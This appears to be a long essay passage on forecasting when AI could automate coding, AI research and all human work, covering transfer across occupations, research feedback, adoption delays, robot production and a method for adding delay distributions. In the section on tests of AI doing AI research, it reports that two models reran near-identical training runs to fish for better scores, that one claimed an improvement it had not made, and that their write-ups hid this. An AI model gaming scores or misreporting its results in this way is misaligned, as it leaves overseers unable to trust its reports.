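The authors moved to uplift partly because of disagreement about the curve. On Kokotajlo's figures, AI's contribution to coding has to double only about four times before AC, so acceleration has little time to build up. If each of those doublings took 10% less time than the last, AC would arrive after 18 months instead of 21. The same assumption cuts the wait in the first row of the table from 44 months to 27.

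### Whether other work keeps pace with coding

AC would automate one occupation. Whether the rest of the economy would soon follow depends on how far progress in coding carries over to other work, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. The team started from the 18,786 tasks in a US government database of occupations. They kept the 63% for which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time, and have so far tested 6,648 of them. GPT-5 turned each task into one or more short, realistic assignments, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered these in writing. People who had worked in the occupation for at least six months then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 means a manager would accept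 the work without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's.

The success rates below come from the 60,845 ratings and are averaged over all 41 models. The projections are for the best models of 2030 and assume that the recent trend continues.

| Quality of the answer | Success rate in the survey | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable without edits | 60% | 88–97% |
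| At least as good as an average worker's | 50% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 78–91% |

Success rates varied surprisingly little between fields, from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. Computing and mathematics scored 56%, so coding was not ahead of other work on this test. Task length also made little difference. When a task would take a person ten times as long, the success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower, a decline about a quarter as steep as in METR's data. Mertens and colleagues describe this pattern as a rising tide, in which AI improves at nearly everything at once, rather than a series of waves that each overwhelm a narrow group of tasks.

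The shallow slope means that doubling times from different studies are not comparable. The time horizon in the MIT data doubles every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's, but the same progress halves the failure rate only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. When success hardly depends on task length, raising the success rate from 60% to 66% makes the horizon ten times longer. With METR's steeper slope, the same improvement would less than double it. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which is more useful for forecasting automation because an employer cares how often the work is good enough.

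A 97% success rate would still fall short of full automation, because somebody would have to find the bad answers. If a job consists of 20 such tasks a week and failures are independent, AI would complete a week without an unacceptable answer 54% of the time at a 97% success rate, and only 8% of the time at 88%. Mertens and colleagues expect nearly perfect results at average-worker quality by about 2035, but they regard all their projections as the fast end of what is plausible, because growth in computing power may slow.

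The test also covers the easier part of most jobs. Every assignment contained all the information needed, and the answer was a text of at most 700 words. The models did not have to open files, find out what a client wanted or return to the work a week later. They scored high on repair work, for example, even though they only wrote about repairs. METR's assessment of Anthropic has a related limitation. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

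AI performs much worse at tasks that require it to look at a screen and operate a computer than at coding. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that time horizons for these computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than in METR's main results for coding. A model with a five-hour horizon in coding could therefore have a three-minute horizon in computer use. Both horizons were doubling about twice a year. At that rate, computer use would take between 2.7 and 3.3 years to reach the level coding had already reached.

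An Epoch AI researcher also gave three real work tasks to AI agents available in early 2026. The agents built an interactive website for an economic model, which would take a person several days, but it was full of wrong results. They wrote an article with so many small errors that the researcher would rather have started over. They did worst at the most routine task, copying a finished article onto two websites, which would take a person two hours. One agent made up the footnotes. The researcher estimated a 50% chance that AI could do the website task by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by about the start of 2029.

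The researcher did not expect to be out of work by then. When AI takes over one part of a job, people move to parts that nobody had thought to list. If AI learns to prepare good podcast questions, for example, the hard part becomes asking the right follow-up during the conversation. Someone who forecasts a job's automation from a few of its tasks is therefore likely to give too early a date.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, takes this argument further and expects full automation to take decades. Erdil argues in part that AI has lacked abilities that most jobs need, such as staying on course through a long project, and that success in coding or mathematics is a poor guide to when it will acquire them. The computer-use results support Erdil's claim about the size of the gap but not the forecast of decades. An ability that is three years behind coding but improving at the same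 speed delays automation by three years. A 20-year delay would require about seven such lags to emerge one after another, or one ability that hardly improves at all. The MIT results suggest that written work is unlikely to depend on an ability that improves so slowly. They have no bearing on physical work, or on jobs that depend on dealing with the same people for months.

Lifland forecasts AC first because he expects automated coding to lead to automated AI research, and that research to produce the abilities AI still lacks for other work. His argument therefore does not rely on coding skill transferring to other work.

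## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

Lifland's reasoning depends on research feedback, in which AI systems that do AI research speed up AI progress. Two forecasters who agree about how good AI is now, how fast it has been improving and what full automation requires can still give dates years apart because they make different assumptions about feedback. Suppose full automation would take six more years if researchers worked without AI. It would take two years if AI made research three times as fast on average over the whole period, and five years if AI made it 1.2 times as fast.

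### From faster coding to a better model

A new idea goes through four main steps before it can speed up the next round of research.

1. Researchers choose which experiment to run.
2. They write the code for it.
3. Chips run the experiment, and the researchers use the results to choose the next one.
4. The company trains a new model that incorporates the ideas that worked. This model then helps with the first two steps.

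Although AI can write code many times faster than a person, it can't make a chip run faster. It can still save computing time by choosing better experiments. Lifland's median estimate is that the best researcher at an AI company gets about four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher does. An AI that chose as well as the best researcher could speed up progress a good deal without more chips.

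So far AI has contributed much more to coding than to choosing what to research. Epoch AI has divided AI research into over sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's coding agents did more work in every category in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. The agents also needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

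### The limit set by the other steps

If coding is half of the work and becomes 20 times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job goes less than twice as fast:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 20) = 1.9

Even instant coding would only double the speed. The 20-fold figure is Kokotajlo's estimate of coding uplift at AC, so by this calculation, a company that automated all its coding would make its researchers only 1.9 times as productive.

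The calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work. In practice, a researcher with cheap code can test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one is best. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, allows for this with a standard economic formula:

researcher's speed-up = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, g is the speed-up in coding, and σ measures how easily coding can replace other work. If β is 0.5 and g is 20, a researcher becomes 1.9 times as productive when σ is 0 (no replacement), 2.7 times when σ is 0.5, and 4.5 times as σ approaches 1.

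Kwa estimates σ from how much code people at Anthropic produce. In the second quarter of 2026 they merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If each project needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, and the other work had taken half the time, code output could at most have doubled. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that researchers can replace some of the other work with code. For any σ between 0.5 and 2, the increase implies that researchers became about 2.8 times as productive. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most.

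Lines of code are a poor measure of useful output, though. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI, although this estimate is very imprecise. Correcting for the extra code reduces the researcher's speed-up to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be using AI to write programs that contribute little and that they wouldn't have written by hand. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

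### Changes to the AI Futures Model

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, mainly because it used a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The delay would be even longer if both models used the same milestone, since AC is a somewhat lower standard than the earlier model's superhuman coder. Redwood Research has published a similar view, that AI can speed up engineering a good deal before AI progress as a whole becomes much faster.

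In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed how its model handles retraining. Previously, simulated AI systems benefited from a new algorithm without first being retrained with it. The model now simulates the leading company's training run, which makes progress after AC somewhat slower and very fast progress less likely. Halstead suspects that the model still omits other delays of this kind. To allow for them, he gives a 25% chance that the step from AC to TED-AI takes at least six months, even if the model's estimate is shorter.

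The project also corrected an error that anyone extrapolating a trend could make. The model had assumed that progress would currently be just as fast without AI. But if AI is already speeding up research, the measured trend includes some of AI's effect. Adding the full effect to that trend counts part of it twice, which makes the forecast date too early.

### Tests of AI doing AI research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Neither model had seen the human method, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

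GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. The figure rises to 35% under a more generous assessment that doesn't count how much its method slowed down training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither write-up made this clear. Someone therefore has to check all of the AI's results, which also limits the overall speed.

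A lack of ideas was not the only problem. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, released during the study, had probably seen the human method in training, but neither matched the original result. Astra partly rebuilt the method and got the highest score of the models.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a less structured task. They gave agents running Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and web access. They completed all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

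The agents had proposed directions much like the researchers' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They spent less than half of their budget. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way.

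Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach, but a modest bias would not explain such low scores. A bigger limitation for forecasting is that companies have since released better models than those in either study.

AI does far better when a computer can score each attempt. Anthropic set a problem in which a weak model has to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 means the stronger model ends up no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

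METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Because both groups used AI, the total uplift on this task was probably larger. But the task has a clear score, so the result may not apply to research that lacks one.

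### Faster progress at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that feedback has begun comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Thomas reports in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, a French news article, that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the main cause. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. If so, that contribution alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.5 or more.

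This is consistent with the failures in the tests, because Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could carry out a whole project alone, while Anthropic's researchers still choose the projects and check the results. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement. By mid-August 2026, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, and it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" that does well-defined tasks under direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

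METR's result is still less certain than the figure of 1.9 makes it look. Anthropic built the index, and the acceleration is clear only if one includes the company's unreleased models. thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump in early 2026 with no change in the underlying pace. METR also says much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the report had several plausible interpretations.

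Even so, the result weakens the case for the December 2025 change to the AI Futures Model. That change moved the forecast for AC years later because it assumed little speed-up before then, but Anthropic may already have had a substantial one. Forecasts that assume AI won't speed up AI research until it can do the research unaided probably give dates that are too late.

### Computing power or research labour

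AI can provide a company with far more research labour, but every experiment still needs chips. How much the extra labour helps depends on which of the two is scarcer. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up in AI progress = (speed-up in labour)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With no extra computing power, researchers have to become 3.5 times as productive for the rate of progress to double. Kwa's central estimate of a 2.5-fold productivity gain implies a speed-up of about 1.7, which fits METR's finding. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates rely on Anthropic's data, and the exponents are a matter of judgement.

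Those who think labour limits research more than computing power does would raise the first exponent, and those who think the opposite would lower it. The first group can cite METR's conclusion, as thezvi reports it, that nothing it observed would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The second group has some support from OpenAI, which expects that computing power may become a more important limit as AI removes others. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but they also had many more chips than in 2025, so the record does not show whether labour or computing power mattered more.

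The effect on the date can be large. The earlier computing calculation gave 4.9 years for a 200,000-fold increase in effective compute, with physical computation growing fourfold a year and algorithms improving threefold. Suppose AI makes research labour ten times as productive from the first day, and this speeds up only the improvement of algorithms. The last column uses a billion-fold increase, which Davidson's original requirement would imply.

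| Assumption | Exponent on labour | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Years for 200,000-fold | Years for a billion-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research feedback | – | none | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Computing power is the tighter limit | 0.2 | 1.6x | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Greenblatt's rule | 0.55 | 3.5x | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Labour is the tighter limit | 0.9 | 7.9x | 1.2 | 2.0 |

If the requirement is low, feedback shortens the timeline by one year in the second row and nearly four in the last. If it is high, feedback shortens it by between 1.7 and 6.3 years. These estimates cover only cognitive work. The shortest, 1.2 years, is unrealistic because a single training run can last nine months, so only one or two new models would have time to benefit from the better algorithms.

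If computing power is the tighter limit, the date depends heavily on the supply of chips. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule raises the research effort 1.6-fold a year even without help from AI. A shortage of chips would then delay automation both by limiting the size of training runs and by reducing the number of experiments that improve algorithms.

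Diminishing returns could weaken feedback even with plentiful chips, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Naam's *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. In the simplest model of such a loop, each improvement leads to another r times as large, and the loop sustains itself only if r is at least 1. Naam's estimate corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2. The total improvement is then 1 ÷ (1 − r) times the first, so all the later improvements together add only 11% to 25% to it.

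METR's result suggests a stronger feedback loop than this, because r would have to be about a third for AI to make progress one and a half times as fast. Part of the acceleration may be a one-off gain from researchers' first use of capable coding agents, in which case the lasting value of r is lower. But even at a third, the loop would be far from sustaining itself. Full automation would arrive sooner, but the wait would not shrink from years to months.

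## Estimating the delay between feasibility and use

Research feedback could bring forward the year when machines can do all human work, but employers and households would still have to hand the work over. Published estimates of how long that would take range from under three years to several decades. Forecasters disagree about what causes the delay and whether better AI would remove those causes.

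### Causes of delay

Some work needs official permission. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, puts the regulatory delay for Waymo's driverless taxis at about five years. Other delays are much longer. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

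Liability can slow adoption even where AI is legal to use, because someone has to answer for the machine's mistakes. Doctors are allowed to consult a chatbot, but the patient can sue the doctor if the advice turns out badly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, for purposes that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

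Firms also have to change their own procedures. *AI links, 6/21/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes an account of a financial company whose engineers used AI to modernise 100,000 lines of code in a weekend, saving three months of work. The security board then insisted on a line-by-line manual audit, scheduled to take four months. If the old method would have needed three months and the same audit, AI cut the project from seven months to just over four, and instant coding would save only two more days. In the OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence*, organisations that help firms adopt AI report that managers tend to underestimate how much reorganisation it requires.

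Workers and customers can refuse automation. In 2025 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract that keeps a ban on fully automated port equipment until 2030. According to PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 23% of smaller firms say they have gained customers who specifically want a person to do the work. ESPAI's dates don't account for this preference, which could delay adoption indefinitely.

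All of these are institutional friction. Physical delay comes from the time it takes to make the machines. For example, the chips available when TED-AI arrives may be enough for only a fifth of US remote jobs. Covering all of them would require five times the capacity, which would take about 21 months at 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate in the computing power of AI chips sold.

Physical delay and institutional friction respond to different things. More spending can shorten physical delay, though building a robot factory still takes time. A legislature can abolish a licensing rule in a day, or keep it for fifty years after machines have become safer than people. If a war led a government to suspend its licensing rules, institutional friction would shrink, but physical delay might grow because the army would compete for the same chips and motors. A forecaster who has estimated only the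 combined delay can't say how such an event would change the date of full automation.

High costs delay feasibility itself if the definition requires machines to be cheaper than people. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass describes MIT research that found computer vision would be an attractive replacement for less than 4% of American labour, measured by pay. Machines may be technically able to do many other visual tasks, but by HLMI's standard those tasks remain infeasible until the machine costs less than the worker. LEAP's limit on cost is looser, so anyone who starts from LEAP's date has to add the time it takes for prices to fall.

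### How long earlier technologies took

The usual precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* puts the wait for clear gains in productivity at nearly 40 years. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them.

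In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. The lags varied a great deal and were shorter for newer technologies.

Neither figure can be used in a forecast without adjustment. Both periods start too early, because a newly invented technology is seldom better and cheaper than what it replaces. Part of the 40 years was spent making electric power worth adopting, which would count as progress towards feasibility. Both periods also end too early. Comin and Hobijn's lag ends when a country begins to use a technology, and the 40 years ended when the productivity statistics improved, while many factories still ran on steam. Full adoption would require every workplace in every country to use the technology. These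 errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

The personal computer gives a better starting point. Astral Codex Ten estimates that about 20 years passed between PCs becoming invaluable for most jobs and most jobs using them. This is one writer's rough figure, but it measures the delay from a point close to feasibility.

A forecast date for automating all human work also has to allow for differences in AI use between countries. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

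Judging how far any of these cases applies to AI requires knowledge of history as much as of AI. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how technological change works, and that expertise in current AI cannot settle the matter. The adoption of electricity is a good guide if the slow part of adopting AI is redesigning organisations around it, but a poor one if AI can do much of the redesigning itself.

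### How much AI firms used in 2026

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses from a rotating sample of 1.2 million. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services. Since then it has asked whether they use AI in any business function, which raised the figures, so the two series are not comparable. On the broader question, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share of firms using AI rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026. At that pace, about eight percentage points a year, it would take about nine more years for every firm to use AI in at least one business function.

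Other surveys give much higher figures, mostly because they measure something different. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) uses the same official data to show that large firms use AI more than small ones, so *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) gets a higher share when it weights firms by number of employees. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) includes a survey of individuals, who can use AI at work without their employer deciding to adopt it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The highest figure, from The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), covers former participants in a Goldman Sachs business programme, who do not represent small firms in general.

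| Who is counted | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US firms | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | Average of six surveys to October 2026 | 40.7% |
| US firms, weighted by employment | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers using generative AI for their work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Published February 2026 | 69% |
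| Small US firms from the Goldman Sachs programme | August 2026 | 86% |

Firms have predicted their own use of AI quite well over short periods. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that at the start of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and that adoption had reached that level by the end of June. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months, slightly below the share that were using it by the autumn.

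These shares are a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a firm that uses AI to draft one letter counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt itself around AI. Only 15% of the firms in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten said it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over three years. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

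Hours of use will become a worse measure as agents work unattended, because surveys of how long people spend with AI will miss most of what the agents do.

### From more code to more software

Software development shows what happens after workers start using AI seriously. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines public records from the code-hosting site GitHub with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. It compares more than 100,000 developers who adopted a tool with developers who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. As a check, it makes the same comparison for coding tools without AI. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

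| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage at 0.25, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In the formula Kwa used for AI researchers, a value of 0.25 would limit the gain to 2.5-fold if AI made half of a job instantaneous.

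The gains shrink again when the software reaches its users. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has mostly grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to find them, and the data don't show which.

The study omits software that companies write for their own use, where AI may help most. A release can also contain more improvements than it used to, so counting releases probably understates the gain. Neither point is likely to explain the full gap between 180% and 30%.

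### Whether institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor consider software the best place to test claims about AI and jobs, because AI is most capable there and adoption has been exceptionally fast. They state in the title of their June 2026 essay that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. nttvblog's *Software Engineering, Data Science, Measuring Factual Quality in the Age of AI* (2026) reposted part of the essay.

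Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's economic effects to take decades, even if the technology improves very quickly. Someone has to turn a new AI method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. But most of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving the system does not remove them.

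One example is a tool for predicting sepsis that the software company Epic sold to hospitals. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do only after suspecting an infection. Errors like this make hospitals cautious about the next tool. AI may also have to learn each workplace separately, because much of what people in an organisation know is unwritten.

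The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital needed meetings, a contract and training sessions to install a sepsis tool, but doctors began to consult ChatGPT without asking anyone, and one study found that 76% had used it in clinical decisions. AI is general enough to fit into existing work much as a new employee does. Astral Codex Ten extends the argument to obstacles within firms. Companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire people to install, secure and maintain them, but a sufficiently capable AI could do all of that itself and train the human staff as well.

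Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to AI is different from relying on it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The comparison with a new employee also leaves out the institutions that make quick hiring possible. A hospital can hire a newly qualified doctor next month because medical schools, licensing boards, insurers and courts have spent a century settling how to train doctors, approve them and hold them liable. An AI doctor with the same skill would lack these established arrangements. Not every employer would want to hand all its work to AI, either. In an interview quoted in Kling's *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026), Narayanan says he expects AI to do any task that people can specify precisely, and people to keep the unspecified work between those tasks because of "unknown unknowns".

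Astral Codex Ten accepts that regulation is a strong reason to expect a long delay, but thinks it will weaken, because many jobs need no government approval and a good record in those jobs would help AI get approval for others. The blog estimates the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten, and attributes nearly all of the probability beyond ten years to regulation. AI would keep improving in the meantime, since the blog's median wait for AI that surpasses the top human experts in most fields is only four years.

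Both sides may be right, but about different dates. The AI Futures Project is mainly interested in AI companies, governments and armed forces, and a few aggressive adopters among them could change the world long before most dentists use AI. Full adoption depends on the slowest users, so rapid adoption by a few is little reason to expect it sooner. Even Astral Codex Ten's ten-year estimate runs only until AI does half of knowledge work, which leaves the other half and all physical work.

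Tracking whether the delay gets shorter as AI improves would test this dispute better than new model releases would. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their argument, because it concerns what happens after a capability exists. If AI can remove the obstacles to its own use, a larger share of the gains from each generation of tools should reach the final product, at least in work that needs no licence. If institutions determine the delay, better tools should mainly lengthen the queues at the stages that people control.

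The software data so far support Narayanan and Kapoor. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% but releases by only 10%, a little over a quarter as much. With all three generations of tools, the percentage gain in releases was only a sixth of the gain in commits. However, developers used these tools mostly to produce changes rather than to approve them, so the result could reverse quickly if companies began to trust AI to review changes.

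Comparing regulated and unregulated work would provide a second test, but it needs better data than the business surveys offer. Kent Applied puts AI use in health care and social assistance at 27.6%, above the 24.6% for all firms, so regulation has not stopped health providers from using AI for some tasks. The share of diagnoses or prescriptions that AI issues without a doctor's signature would be more informative. AI use can be high even where doctors are still needed, as in radiology. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them.

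Until such evidence arrives, averaging the two positions is a poor compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A forecaster who gives equal weight to delays of 5 and 40 years should keep both in the forecast, because neither side expects the average of 22.5 years.

### Robots and the time to build them

The AI Futures Project concedes that factories and robots present more barriers than office work, though it thinks AI could help overcome them. The first barrier is capability. Industrial robots have long done repetitive work in surroundings arranged for them, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, but general-purpose machines lag behind. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the notes to *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers*, a question about American employment,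 describe humanoid and four-legged robots as not yet ready for mass deployment. The notes also mention unions as slowing automation, and leasing as a way for smaller firms to afford robots.

Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the danger of learning on real roads, where developers could extend their trials only a little at a time because each extension put more people at risk. The AI Futures Project blames the amount of data AI needs to learn, pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice. If future AI learns as efficiently as people do, the next physical skill could take far less than two decades. Developers would still have to prove that the machine was safe, which would take many hours of operation because accidents are rare.

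Production is a separate problem. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, which expected the yearly figure to pass 700,000 in 2028. That is growth of about 7% a year. Suppose that automating physical work took 500 million robots (an invented figure), that manufacturers started at 500,000 a year, and that no robot ever wore out. The time needed depends mostly on how fast production grows:

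| Yearly growth in production | Years to build 500 million | Years to build 5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 63 | 97 |
| 50% | 15 | 21 |
| 100% (doubling) | 10 | 13 |
| 150% (2.5-fold) | 8 | 10 |

At the present growth rate, the physical delay alone would be longer than the wait for productivity gains from electricity. If production doubled every year, a tenfold error in the estimated number of robots would change the delay by only about three years. The computing power of AI chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year, which shows that an industry can expand very quickly when demand is strong enough. But part of that growth came from making each chip more powerful, and a robot that lays bricks or lifts patients can't become 2.5 times as productive every year. Robot makers would have to grow mostly by building more factories, motors and batteries.

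## Comparing forecasts with and without friction

When forecasts give only an adoption date, readers can't tell whether the forecasts differ because of assumptions about how fast AI will progress or about the delay after feasibility. A forecast is more useful if it gives two distributions, one for when full automation becomes feasible and one for when machines do the work. A reader who rejects the assumed delay can then replace it and keep the feasibility forecast.

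### Adding a delay distribution

Three steps turn a feasibility forecast into an adoption forecast:

1. Draw a year at random from the feasibility forecast, so that likelier years come up more often.
2. Draw a delay at random from a forecast of the delay, and add it to the year.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The share of results that fall in or before a given year is the chance of adoption by then.

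The invented forecast gives full automation a 50% chance of becoming feasible by 2040. If delays of 5 and 40 years between feasibility and adoption are equally likely, the chance of adoption by 2075 is half the chance of feasibility by 2070 plus half the chance of feasibility by 2035.

| By the end of | Feasible | In use |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 35% | 5% |
| 2040 | 50% | 18% |
| 2050 | 65% | 29% |
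| 2075 | 80% | 56% |
| 2100 | 90% | 80% |

Including friction moves the median year from 2040 to 2073. The full calculation gives only a 35% chance of adoption by 2062, the year obtained by simply adding the average delay of 22.5 years to 2040. Few combinations lead to adoption near 2062, because most of the short delays have ended by then and none of the long ones have.

The calculation assumes that the delay doesn't depend on when automation becomes feasible, but it might. If AI progresses very fast, legislators and robot makers will have less time to prepare, so early feasibility could bring a longer delay. Suppose the delay is 40 years if automation becomes feasible by 2040, and 5 years if it becomes feasible later. The median is still 2073, but the year by which adoption has a 10% chance of having happened moves from 2037 to 2052. A planner who worries mainly about early automation would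 need to know which assumption the forecaster used.

### The S-shaped adoption curve

A single delay treats all work as passing to machines in the same year. In practice a few users usually start, many follow, and the last ones take a long time. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, represents this with a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

share in use = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))

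Here t is the year, m is the year when adoption reaches half its ceiling, and k is the rate parameter. Adoption reaches 10% of its ceiling when k × (t − m) is −2.2 and 90% when it is 2.2, so going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 ÷ k years. That is 10 years if k is 0.44 and 40 years if k is 0.11.

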